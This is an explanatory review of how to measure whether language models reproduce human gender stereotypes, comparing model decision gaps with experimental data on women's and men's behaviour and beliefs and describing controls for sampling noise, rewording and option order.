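# Do language models reproduce human gender stereotypes in their decisions, and how can this be measured?

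## What would it mean for a language model to mirror a gender stereotype?

A gender stereotype is a widely shared belief about how women and men differ or how they should behave. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which records both what women and men do and what people think of them. Changing a man to a woman in a prompt sometimes changes the model's answer. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to find out whether these changes match the real behaviour of women and men, people's beliefs about them, or neither. This matters because companies use models to sort job applicants, the public asks them for advice, and some researchers use them in place of human subjects.

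### How a model arrives at an answer

A model builds its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, about 3.5 English characters for Claude according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called a decoder then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

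$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a case with four candidate tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the leading token has a probability of 0.64, so a decoder that draws at random will pick something else more than a third of the time. At 0.5 the leader's probability rises to 0.87, and at 2 it falls to 0.45.

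Even at a temperature of zero, when the decoder always takes the top token, a model's output can vary between runs. Computers round as they add, so the order of an addition affects the last digits of the sum. Servers process many users' requests together, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the make-up of a batch can change that order, and with it which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Some current models don't offer the setting. Real Python, a programming site, notes that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature except 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Many newer models also generate reasoning before they answer, which adds many more draws before the decision. Users of Claude Opus 5.5 cannot turn this reasoning off, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

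So a single answer is weak evidence, and experimenters run each prompt many times and compare rates. The size of a gender gap in these rates depends partly on the temperature and on how close the decision was to begin with, which makes it hard to compare with the size of a human gap. Suppose options A and B have equal scores, and a gender cue (a label, name, pronoun or other detail that signals gender) adds 0.4 to the score of A. At a temperature of 1, the model's rate of choosing A rises from 50% to 60%. At 0.5, it rises to 69%. If A had already led by 3, the same cue would have raised the rate only from 95% to 97% at a temperature of 1.

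Everything so far applies to a model that has only been through pretraining, its first pass over the text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Typically, developers train it on examples of good answers, then have people rank alternative answers and adjust the model towards the ones they ranked higher. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o-mini "What is 44:4" under two user names. Before the last stage of post-training, "Melissa" got a reply about the ratio of adults to infants and "Anthony" got one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. Two pairs of replies are weak evidence, but across four models the researchers found biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after the last stage than before it.

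Post-training may also overcorrect. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, asked models for stories about people in various occupations. GPT-2 XL, which predates heavy post-training, made the main character a man in 82% of its stories, while in ten recent models women typically had between 65% and just over 80% of the leading roles. GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller than most of the others, so post-training may not explain the whole difference.

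### Where gender enters

Gender can belong to the person the model plays, the person it judges, or the person who asks it for help.

A persona prompt is an instruction to a model to answer as a certain kind of person. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Li, Shirado and Das (2025) told a model that it was Clara, a 42-year-old mother of two whose phone had just shown a flood warning, and asked whether she would evacuate or stay. They used male characters in other runs and compared how often the male and female characters evacuated.

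A model might judge a person, for example by reading a job application and recommending for or against an interview. The natural test is a gender swap, which compares the model's decisions on two prompts that differ only in the gender cue. *Bias and Fairness in Chatbots* (2023) classifies this test under counterfactual fairness, the principle that a decision about a person should stay the same when a sensitive attribute such as gender changes.

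The third possibility is that the model applies the stereotype to the user. Eloundou and colleagues imagine a chatbot that gets the same query from Mary and John, and advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. The user's name need not appear in the query, because some chatbots store it from earlier conversations.

Each of these roles needs a different human benchmark (the human data against which a model's gender effect is compared), even though a gender effect in any of them can be called "gender bias". For Clara, the benchmark is the choices of real women and men facing floods. For the job application, it is the decisions of human recruiters, and for Mary and John, it is the advice that human advisers give. A model could match people in one role but not in another.

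### Differences, stereotypes and unequal outcomes

A gender difference is a measured difference in how women and men behave. A gender stereotype is a belief about women or men that people can hold whether or not behaviour supports it. The classic studies cited in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) found that people associated warmth and expressiveness with women, and competence and rationality with men. An unequal outcome is a gap in what women and men end up with, such as pay or board seats.

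The three can cause one another, which is why they get confused. Exley, Hauser and colleagues (2022), in *Believed gender differences in social preferences*, cite research in which women negotiate less and ask for less. Such behaviour could lower their pay, but belief alone could do similar harm. An employer who expects women to favour equal shares, even wrongly, might pass them over for a job that involves handing out unequal rewards. So if a model ranks women lower for such a job, the outcome is unequal, but the ranking alone doesn't show whether a stereotype caused it.

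A stereotype can have some truth in it. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) models a person who judges a group by giving too much weight to whatever is more common in it than in a comparison group. The resulting beliefs start from a real difference but distort it, particularly when the two groups are similar. In an experiment on sharing money, *Gender differences in altruism* (2016) found that women gave 0.55 points more than men on a ten-point scale, while participants expected a gap of 1.72 points.

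If the gender differences people believe in and the actual differences in behaviour often have the same direction but different sizes, then a model whose women are more generous than its men is consistent with both. The direction of the difference alone can't show whether the model is reproducing the stereotype or the behaviour.

### Three gaps and some noise

Exley and colleagues have a convenient notation. $D(F)$ is the rate at which women actually make some choice and $D(M)$ the rate for men, while $B(F)$ and $B(M)$ are the rates that people expect. Write $P(F)$ and $P(M)$ for the model's rates under a female and a male cue. Then

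$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = P(F) - P(M)$$
$$\Delta_{\text{behaviour}} = D(F) - D(M)$$
$$\Delta_{\text{belief}} = B(F) - B(M)$$

An experiment measures the model's gap plus noise, $\Delta_{\text{model}} + \varepsilon$. The noise $\varepsilon$ comes from random sampling and from the shift that any small edit to the prompt would have caused, whether or not the edit involved gender.

Comparing the model's gap with a human benchmark, which may be behaviour or belief, can give five results. The last column uses a hypothetical human gap of +10 percentage points.

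| Result | What happens when the gender cue changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Answers move no more than noise would move them | About 0 |
| Mirroring | The gap matches the human one in direction and size | About +10 |
| Exaggeration | Same direction, clearly larger | +30 |
| Reversal | Opposite direction | −10 |
| Change with no consistent direction | Answers move, but the sign depends on the question or the wording | +15 in one wording, −15 in another |

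Some results don't fit a single row. A gap of +4 would lie between no effect and mirroring, so it is best to report the number. The last row can also look like the first when results are averaged, because +15 and −15 average to zero. A small change in wording can change the result. Eloundou and colleagues studied a request to ChatGPT for 5 "ECE" projects, where "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering replies varied with the user's name, but the difference between the names disappeared when they replaced "5" with "some".

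Whether a model counts as mirroring a gender stereotype can depend on which human studies it is compared with. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had the model Qwen choose between gambles and sure payments as "Joseph" or as "Kelly", 100 times for each gamble. The estimates of Qwen's attitudes to risk and loss were the same for both names to two decimal places, showing no gender effect. This result matches the human studies that find negligible gender differences in loss aversion, but not those that find women more averse to losses.

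It is hard to establish that a model exaggerates a gender gap, because this requires a measurement of the human gap on a comparable task. Li and colleagues describe the gaps in their simulations as markedly larger than real ones, but they explain that they could systematically check only the direction of the gaps, because they could not reproduce the circumstances of the human studies.

### One gap, two verdicts

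How a model's choices are judged depends heavily on the benchmark, as an invented example shows. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. Suppose a model plays the game 1,000 times as a woman and 1,000 times as a man, and splits the money equally in 52% of the games it plays as a woman and 40% of those it plays as a man. Suppose also that 41% of real women and 40% of real men split it equally, and that people asked to guess these rates say 51% for women and 39% for men.

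| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 52% | 40% | +12 |
| Human behaviour | 41% | 40% | +1 |
| Human belief | 51% | 39% | +12 |

The model's gap greatly exaggerates the difference in human behaviour, but it mirrors the difference people believe exists. Sampling noise can't explain the mismatch with behaviour, because with 1,000 runs on each side the 95% margin of error is about 4 points, which puts the model's gap between 8 and 16. With 100 runs on each side, the margin would be about 14 points and the experiment would be inconclusive. A researcher who had only the data on human behaviour would report that the model exaggerates a real difference, while one who also had the data on beliefs would suspect that the model had picked up what people believe.

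The numbers are made up but plausible. Among the undergraduates Exley and colleagues tested, 32% of women and 32% of men chose the equal split in this game, yet participants expected women to choose it more often than men.

Chen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with real models. They gave each model a prompt that named an occupation, without any gender cue, and asked for the opening of a story, then recorded whether the main character had a woman's or a man's name. They collected 75 stories for each of 106 occupations from each of ten models and ranked the occupations from most female to most male for each model. They compared this ranking with one from US labour statistics and another from people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. All ten models' rankings agreed more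 closely with the ratings than with the labour statistics. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the labour statistics, and for Gemma 2 27B it was 0.72 and 0.62.

The margin is modest, between 0.03 and 0.12, and some of it may be an artefact. The labour statistics combine jobs that the ratings separate, such as writer and author, and this alone could lower the agreement. More strikingly, the models matched beliefs about the order of occupations, but their overall share of women was far higher than in either benchmark. Anyone who measured only that share would have concluded that the models had overturned the stereotype.

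### Which gap should a user want?

Someone who uses a model to simulate human subjects generally wants $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ to equal $\Delta_{\text{behaviour}}$. Li and colleagues give the example of a policymaker testing a change to disaster plans. If women actually evacuate more than men, a simulation without that difference will give worse predictions. A simulation that reproduces the difference people believe in, instead of the real one, will also mislead. A charity that planned an appeal around the invented model above would expect women to choose equal splits far more often than men, but would find almost no difference. Adding detail to persona prompts does not reliably help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that it made the simulated people more alike and often made the simulation less accurate.

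Some simulations should reproduce what people believe, even if the belief is wrong. In one of the experiments by Exley and colleagues, low-performing workers, who stood to gain from equal pay, favoured female employers because they expected women to choose equal pay more often. A model simulating those workers should reproduce that expectation, whether or not it is accurate.

Someone who uses a model to decide about people usually wants $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ to be zero, whatever the human benchmarks are. If two applicants have the same record and differ only in gender, counterfactual fairness requires the same decision for both, even if a stereotype is true on average. A model that perfectly mirrored human stereotypes would therefore work well in the policymaker's simulation but be defective in the recruiter's software.

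Advice is less clear-cut. Eloundou and colleagues note that a chatbot has reason to ignore a user's name because names are an unreliable guide to gender, but they also acknowledge that tailoring an answer to the user's demographic group could sometimes make it more helpful. They therefore focus on the differences that are hardest to defend, namely worse answers for one group and answers that perpetuate a harmful stereotype.

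## How do women and men differ in their decisions, and what do people believe about it?

Economists have measured gender differences in decisions for decades, mostly with short games played for real money. These games cover four areas: risk, generosity, trust and cooperation, and willingness to compete. The gaps are usually small and vary a good deal with the task, so there is often no single human gap to compare with a model's.

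### How big is a small effect?

One experiment counts dollars given away and another counts cautious choices. To compare them, researchers convert the gap into an effect size, usually Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_F - \bar{x}_M}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_F$ and $\bar{x}_M$ are the averages for women and men, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect sizes below are absolute values, with the higher-scoring group named in the text.

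Suppose that willingness to take risks follows a bell curve among women and another of the same width among men, and that the men's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, then

$$\text{overlap} = 2\,\Phi(-d/2) \approx 92\%$$
$$P(\text{random man} > \text{random woman}) = \Phi(d/\sqrt{2}) \approx 56\%$$

Given a randomly chosen man and woman, someone who always guessed that the man was the bigger risk-taker would be right 56% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. The gap also looks modest when expressed as a difference in rates, as in most experiments with language models. If people accept a gamble whenever their willingness to take risks exceeds the midpoint between the male and female averages, 54% of men and 46% of women will accept.

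An experimenter needs about 390 women and 390 men to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as $d = 0.2$ at the usual 5% significance level. Most of the experiments below had far fewer participants.

### Risk

Croson and Gneezy (2009), in *Gender Differences in Preferences*, reviewed ten studies of gambles with known odds, along with data on pensions and other investments, and concluded that women are more averse to risk than men. The gap was smaller, and often absent, among managers and professionals. Charness and Gneezy (2012) reached the same conclusion from the investment game, in which a player divides a sum between a safe account and a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 2.5 times the stake and a 50% chance of paying nothing. Men usually staked more than women, by about 10–15% of the starting sum.

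According to *A Feminist Review of Behavioral Economic Research on Gender Differences*, the economist Julie Nelson argued that her colleagues had come to treat a gender difference as interesting in itself, and that reporting one without assessing its size encourages confirmation bias and publication bias. The reviewers examined 208 articles but could calculate effect sizes for only 81 studies from them.

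Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, tested the consensus on a different task, Charles Holt and Susan Laury's lottery list, which researchers also give to language models. The player makes ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays \$2.00 or \$1.60, and a riskier one, which pays \$3.85 or \$0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same in both lotteries and rises in steps of 10 points, from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. Most people start with the safer lottery and switch at some point. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would make four safe choices, because the riskier lottery pays more on average from the fifth choice on. Each additional safe choice indicates more aversion to risk.

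More than 500 published papers had cited this task, but only 20 reported results by gender, and three of those found a clear gap. Filippin and Crosetto therefore asked researchers for their data and assembled 54 published replications with about 7,000 participants. Five of the 54 showed a statistically significant gender gap. In the pooled individual data, men made an average of 5.46 safe choices and women 5.78 ($d = 0.17$).

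The figure of five in 54 makes the gap look rarer than it probably is. Detecting $d = 0.17$ reliably takes about 540 people of each gender, and none of the 54 studies had that many, so most would have missed a real gap of this size. The pooled estimate is better evidence. It supports the critics in a different way, because the gap it shows is less than a third of the gap in the investment game.

*Gender differences in risk attitudes* (Filippin, 2016) compares four tasks. The last two columns of this table come from applying the formulas above to Filippin's effect sizes.

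| Task | $d$ (women more cautious) | Overlap | Chance that a random woman is more cautious than a random man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb task: collect boxes for money, one of which hides a bomb that destroys the earnings | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Holt and Laury's lottery list | 0.17 | 93% | 55% |
| Investment game | 0.55 | 78% | 65% |
| Eckel and Grossman's task: pick one of five gambles, from a sure \$16 to an even chance of \$48 or nothing | 0.55 | 78% | 65% |

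The two tasks with the larger gap both offer a completely safe option and keep the odds at 50–50 while varying the amounts. Holt and Laury's list does neither. Filippin and Crosetto could not tell which of these features, if either, causes the gap.

The conclusion of a model study can depend heavily on whether the model is compared with people's beliefs or with their actual choices. Suppose a model made five safe choices on Holt and Laury's list when answering as a man and six when answering as a woman. That would match the common view that women are more cautious, but the gap would be about three times as large as the one between men and women.

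### Generosity

In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether women give more than men. Croson and Gneezy describe one by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman in which women gave \$1.60 of \$10 on average and men \$0.82. In another, by Gary Bolton and Elena Katok, women gave \$1.23 and men \$1.13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

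*Are women more generous than men?* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2021) collects the raw data of 53 studies with 15,016 participants. Many of these studies were not about gender, which helps against publication bias because their publication depended less on finding a gap. Women gave 4 percentage points more of the sum than men ($d = 0.16$). The gap was 2.3 points ($d = 0.10$) when the money went to an anonymous person and 10.9 points ($d = 0.35$) when it went to a charity. The charity gap falls to 8 points without a study that allowed people to give only everything or nothing.

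Even among games with an anonymous recipient, the true gap varied between experiments, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If the gap follows a bell curve, men give more than women in about a quarter of settings. The typical study of this kind had only a 9% chance of detecting the average gap, so it is unsurprising that early studies disagreed. A second meta-analysis, *Gender and other moderators of giving in the dictator game* (Doñate-Buendía, García-Gallego and Petrović, 2022), covered 136 experimental conditions and also found that women gave more on average.

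### Trust and cooperation

In the trust game, the first player can send money to the second. The experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, and the second player decides how much to return. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure reciprocity.

Croson and Gneezy list 18 studies that compared how much women and men trusted. Men trusted more in nine and women in one, six found no difference, and the results of the other two depended on the setting. For reciprocity, women returned more in seven studies and men in one, while ten found no difference. Women may send less money without trusting people less, because sending money is a gamble and anyone who dislikes risk will send less, however honest they think the other player is.

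Small changes to the game can reverse the gap between women and men. In an experiment by Eckel and Rick Wilson, men trusted their partner in 92% of cases and women in 64% when they had only written information about the partner. When they saw a photograph instead, the rates were 73% for men and 88% for women. Croson and Gneezy take such reversals as evidence that women respond more to social cues, which would explain why findings are so inconsistent. Some of their evidence is weak, because men's behavior changed nearly as much as women's. In the photograph experiment, men's choices moved by 19 points and women's by 24. Between the two early dictator experiments, men's giving changed by 31 cents and women's by 37.

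Women and men differ even less consistently in how often they cooperate. Economists often study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Exley and colleagues found that 27% of female students and 36% of male students cooperated, while in an online sample 47% of women and 47% of men did. In a public goods game, where players choose whether to pay into a common pot, male students contributed more often than female students (43% against 36%), but women contributed slightly more often than men online (56% against 52%). Only the gap between students in the prisoner's dilemma came close to statistical significance.

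### Willingness to compete

The best-known gender gap in this literature comes from an experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund (2007), whose design Buser (2026) describes in *Gender differences in willingness to compete*. Students did simple sums over three rounds. In the first, they earned 50 cents per correct answer. In the second, they competed in four-person tournaments, where the winner earned \$2 per correct answer and the others earned nothing. Before the third, they chose between these two payment schemes. Women and men performed about equally well, but 73% of the men chose the tournament, compared with 35% of the women.

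Later studies found much smaller gaps. Markowsky and Beblo (2022), in *When do we observe a gender gap in competition entry?*, combined 110 studies and found that men chose the tournament 13 percentage points more often than women, about a third of the original gap. The gap was largest when students did maths in a laboratory and almost disappeared in verbal tasks, in other age groups and in settings closer to everyday life. Buser cites a representative sample of working-age Dutch people in which 34% of men and 22% of women chose to compete.

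Researchers disagree about what causes this gap. Men in the original experiment were more confident of winning, but even among students who believed they were the best in their group, 80% of men and 50% of women entered the competition. Niederle and Vesterlund attributed part of the gap to a distaste for competition itself. Other economists have since shown that measuring confidence and attitudes to risk more carefully can reduce the unexplained part to zero. Roel van Veldhuizen removed the competition from the decision while keeping its risks, and the gap barely changed. Buser concludes that competitiveness is probably a distinct trait, but that the evidence for a gender difference in it is less conclusive. The gap in choices is therefore a more reliable benchmark than any claim about women's taste for competition.

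### Differences between countries

Most of these experiments used participants from rich Western countries, but *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality* (Falk and Hermle, 2018) used a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. According to a news report on the research, *Study shows gender preferences differ more in countries that are more affluent* (2018), women were on average more altruistic and trusting than men, less willing to take risks and less patient. In trust games, men tend to be more trusting than women, perhaps because the games put money at risk and a survey question does not.

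The gaps were larger in richer countries with more gender equality. Falk and Hermle suggest that people who no longer struggle to subsist have more freedom to follow their own preferences, which differ by gender. Cerioli and Formozov (2024), in *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences in Economic Preferences*, reproduced the main results but questioned several choices in the method.

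Klinowski and Niederle (2024), in *Gender-equality paradox in competitiveness*, used competitiveness to test the explanation that resources free people to act on their preferences. More than 500,000 students in 77 countries rated how competitive they were. Boys rated themselves significantly more competitive than girls in 74% of the countries and significantly less in 13%, and the gap was again larger in more equal countries. Boys' ratings were about the same everywhere, while girls rated themselves less competitive in richer and more equal countries. This doesn't fit the explanation, which predicts that boys in richer countries would be more competitive than boys elsewhere.

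Among children of immigrants who grew up in the same country, girls whose parents came from more gender-equal countries were also less competitive, while boys showed no such pattern. This suggests that culture, specifically ideas about what girls are like, affects how competitive girls are. The evidence covers only one self-reported trait among teenagers, so it can't establish whether culture has a similar effect on risk-taking or generosity.

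A small gender gap in a model's decisions might match the gap among people in one country and understate it in another, so anyone who compares a model with people has to decide which women and men to use.

### What people expect

Exley and colleagues measured beliefs and behaviour in the same games. Participants played seven games, including the dictator game, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma, with their own money at stake. In other rounds, they faced the same choices as outsiders, dividing money between two other people. The seven games, two roles and two samples, one of students and one recruited online, gave 28 comparisons between women and men. Participants also guessed what percentage of women and of men had chosen the more generous, cooperative or equal option, and could earn money for accurate guesses.

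They expected women to choose that option more often in all 28 comparisons, by 8 to 13 percentage points. The researchers found no significant difference between women's and men's actual choices in 24 of them. Women chose the option more often in two of the other four, and men did in the remaining two. The average actual gap across all 28 comparisons was within half a percentage point of zero.

The belief that women are more generous than men was right in some cases. In the dictator game, female and male students chose the equal split equally often, but in the online sample 60% of women and 46% of men chose it. That 14-point gap is at least as large as the one people expected. A model with a 12-point gap in this game would therefore exaggerate the gender difference among the students but roughly match the one among the online participants. People are wrong mainly because they apply the belief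 to every game, including those where women are no more generous than men.

Both women and men held the belief, and it persisted when Exley and colleagues disguised their interest in gender by describing people with several demographic details. One likely source is experience outside the laboratory. People may see mothers do more childcare than fathers, for example, and apply such observations to unfamiliar games. Participants expected a larger gap if they named a woman when asked to think of someone generous, or if they had spent more of their childhood with female caretakers. These are correlations, but in a further experiment the researchers changed participants' beliefs by showing them the choices of one man and one woman, even though the participants had already learned how women and men behaved in general.

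Participants with management and hiring experience thought the belief would help women in cooperative workplaces and harm them in competitive ones. Galos and Coppock (2023) examined employers' actual decisions across 57 hiring experiments and found a slight average advantage for women of 1.2 percentage points.

The claim that people exaggerate gender differences is less secure for risk than for generosity, because the measured gap in risk-taking varies by task. This leaves no single gap to compare with a general belief that women are cautious. Eckel and Grossman asked people to guess which of the five gambles others had picked. Both women and men expected women to pick safer ones, which women do in that task. But the gap shrinks or vanishes in other tasks, so Filippin argues that belief in it is stronger than the evidence.

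Women's and men's willingness to compete at a task seems to be related to which gender people believe is better at it. Hild and Hilweg-Waldeck (2026), in *Competing Against Stereotypes*, gathered 127 papers that used 30 tasks, from throwing balls into a bucket to recognising emotions in faces. They asked 749 Americans to guess how well women and men had done on 23 of the tasks. Participants expected men to score 25% higher at throwing balls and women to score 15% higher at recognising emotions. These beliefs accounted for 54% of the variation between tasks in the gender gap in competing. Men were keener than women to compete at tasks people thought men did better, and the gap shrank or reversed at tasks people thought women did better.

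Hild and Hilweg-Waldeck contrast this with real differences in performance, which explained only 1.7% of the variation. That comparison somewhat overstates how much more beliefs explained, because the 1.7% comes from a larger and more varied set of samples. In the 23 tasks used to study beliefs, performance explained about 15%, still much less than beliefs did.

It is also unclear whether the beliefs cause the gap. When the researchers presented the same card game as a "Math task" instead of a "Memory task", the share of participants who thought men were better at it rose by 12 percentage points, but the gender gap in competing did not change. A stronger version of the experiment had the same result. Behaviour and stereotype still vary together across these tasks, so a model that has men compete more than women at maths but not at recognising emotions could have learned that pattern from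 either one.

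## When an answer changes with gender, how do we know it is not noise?

If a model's answer changes after a gender swap, that alone is weak evidence that gender caused the change, because other small edits change answers too. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this on 919 multiple-choice questions about diagnosing patients, after removing the questions where gender was medically relevant. They made two altered copies of each question. In one, they swapped every gendered word, such as "he" to "she". In the other, they kept the gender and reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. A model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer after 14.9% of the gender swaps and 14.1% of the rewordings, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

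The flip rate is the share of prompt pairs in which the decision changes. Gender swaps had a flip rate of 14.9%, but the flip rate for rewordings suggests that most of those changes came from prompt sensitivity, the tendency of a model's answer to change with wording, order or format that should not matter. The 14.9% therefore probably overstates how often a patient's gender alters a diagnosis. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, flipped after 7.4% of the gender swaps and 6.0% of the rewordings. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so gender did seem to affect the larger model, but less than the 7.4% alone suggests.

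### Running the same prompt again

Answers also vary between runs of the same prompt. The noise floor is the flip rate when nothing relevant changes.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured this noise for a medical agent, a program in which a model makes a series of linked decisions about one patient. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each with identical prompts and recorded six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Comparing every pair of runs gives 45 comparisons per decision in each case, or 4,320 in total. The decisions of the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, differed in 374 of these comparisons, or 8.7%.

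The noise floor was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The researchers gave the model no criteria for the second decision, so it may have interpreted the question differently each time. The model gave the same answer in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the whole floor came from the other 21. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted it. A floor measured on one model or decision is therefore a poor guide to the floor for another.

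Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this noise. It eliminated disagreement between repeated answers to the same prompt in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and reduced it from 23.8% to 2.7% in the fourth. A model on a commercial server still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons.

But a test at temperature zero can mislead if the real system samples at random. A gender cue that moves the probability of "yes" from 49% to 51% will flip the test's answer every time, while one that moves it from 60% to 90% will never flip it. Taking the majority of five runs has a similar drawback, and it removed only 39% of the main model's floor. Running both versions of the prompt many times at the real system's settings is safer. Mixing the two versions in random order also helps, because a busy server or an unannounced update will then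 affect both genders alike.

### Rewording the prompt

Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't measure prompt sensitivity, because the wording never changes. Yang and colleagues show how much prompt sensitivity matters in a reanalysis of MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the patient can manage at home. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases or added colourful language. These four edits, three questions and two models gave 24 combinations.

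In 14 of the 24 cases, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the prompt did. In only two of those 14 did it also change them more than a harmless rewording did, and both involved colourful language. The only two gender effects among the 14 were no larger than the effect of a harmless rewording. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to two.

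For a fair comparison, the rewording has to be about as large as the gender swap. When the researchers increased the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore matched the size of the two edits in each case. For one patient, described as "28F", swapping the gender changed one of 58 tokens, so the matching rewording also changed one, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

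Their main test uses the model's answer probabilities instead of its final answers. Let $P_i$ be the probabilities for case $i$ in its original wording, $P_i^{G}$ those after the gender swap and $P_i^{R}$ those after the rewording. Then

$$\Delta_i = d(P_i, P_i^{G}) - d(P_i, P_i^{R})$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. One of the measures they use for $d$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A paired t-test then checks whether the average of $\Delta_i$ is above zero. This method registers a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, which a flip rate usually misses because "yes" is still the likeliest answer. It requires access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide. For flip rates, the researchers redraw the cases at random many times and count how often the swap's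 flip rate is no higher than the rewording's.

Yang and colleagues also repeated an older study of bias in pain treatment, in which GPT-2 Large decided whether to treat patients from eight groups defined by race and gender. Of the 28 pairs of groups, five differed significantly in how likely the model was to refuse treatment. In four of those five, a rewording of matching size also had a significant effect. This weakens the original finding but doesn't refute it, because one effect could still be larger than the other, and this part of the study did not test for that difference.

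Comparing a gender swap with a rewording can also hide a real effect. If the rewording subtly changes the meaning, for example by making the patient sound less reliable, the comparison overestimates how much answers change from noise alone.

These tests also ignore the direction in which answers move and measure only the size of the change. In a set of 70 decisions about people, changing a man to a woman raised the log-odds of "yes" in Llama 3.1 70B by 0.33 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 58%. The tests could not distinguish this from the effect of rewording. Harmless rewordings should push some answers up and others down, while a gender effect may push most of them the same way.

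### Placebo changes

A placebo change is an edit that carries no gender information but matches the gender cue in size and position. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, used one to check an experiment on race. They gave five models a multiple-choice test of bias and added "White", "Black" or the placebo word "standing" to the descriptions of people. The table shows how each word changed the models' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

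| Model | "White" | "Black" | "standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +0.065 | +0.174 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +0.034 | +0.118 | −0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.016 | +0.201 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Average | +0.025 | +0.102 | −0.008 |

In the first three models, "Black" had a far larger effect than "standing", so adding an extra word can't by itself explain the effect of "Black". The result for "White" is less convincing. In GPT-5-mini, "standing" moved the score more than twice as far as "White" did, in the opposite direction, and in Qwen3-235B, "standing" had a larger effect than either race word. The average effect of "standing" is small partly because its increases and decreases cancel out. It would also be better to use several placebo words, since one is a small sample.

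The experiment did not test gender words, but its method is easy to adapt to them. If the cue is "a female applicant", a placebo might be "a left-handed applicant". If the cue is a name, the experimenter can swap one woman's name for another's. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used a similar check when studying how five models judge job applicants, borrowers and patients. In some prompts, all the candidates had names of the same race and gender. The researchers divided these names into made-up groups, so any difference between the groups was a false alarm.

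### Option order and answer format

A model that chooses between two applicants may favour the one it reads first. Suppose it picks the first applicant 60% of the time, regardless of gender. If the experimenter always lists the woman first, the model will pick her in 60% of the comparisons and seem biased towards women. Listing her first in half of the prompts brings her share to 50%.

The two CVs may also differ in quality, so each should appear under both genders, which makes four prompts for every pair. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* compared a man's CV with a woman's and then swapped the genders.

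Position in a list can matter as much as the attribute under study. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four candidates, being listed first gave a candidate an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. That difference could be due to chance, but a study that did not balance the order of candidates could easily have mistaken an effect of position for demographic bias.

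The answer format can also affect the result. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models chose women's résumés more often than men's in head-to-head comparisons, but rated them about equally when they saw one résumé at a time. If two résumés differ only in name and order, a model that must choose one could decide every case on a weak preference. *Beyond the Name* (2026) varied the answers that nine models could give about résumés, to separate discrimination from effects of the answer format.

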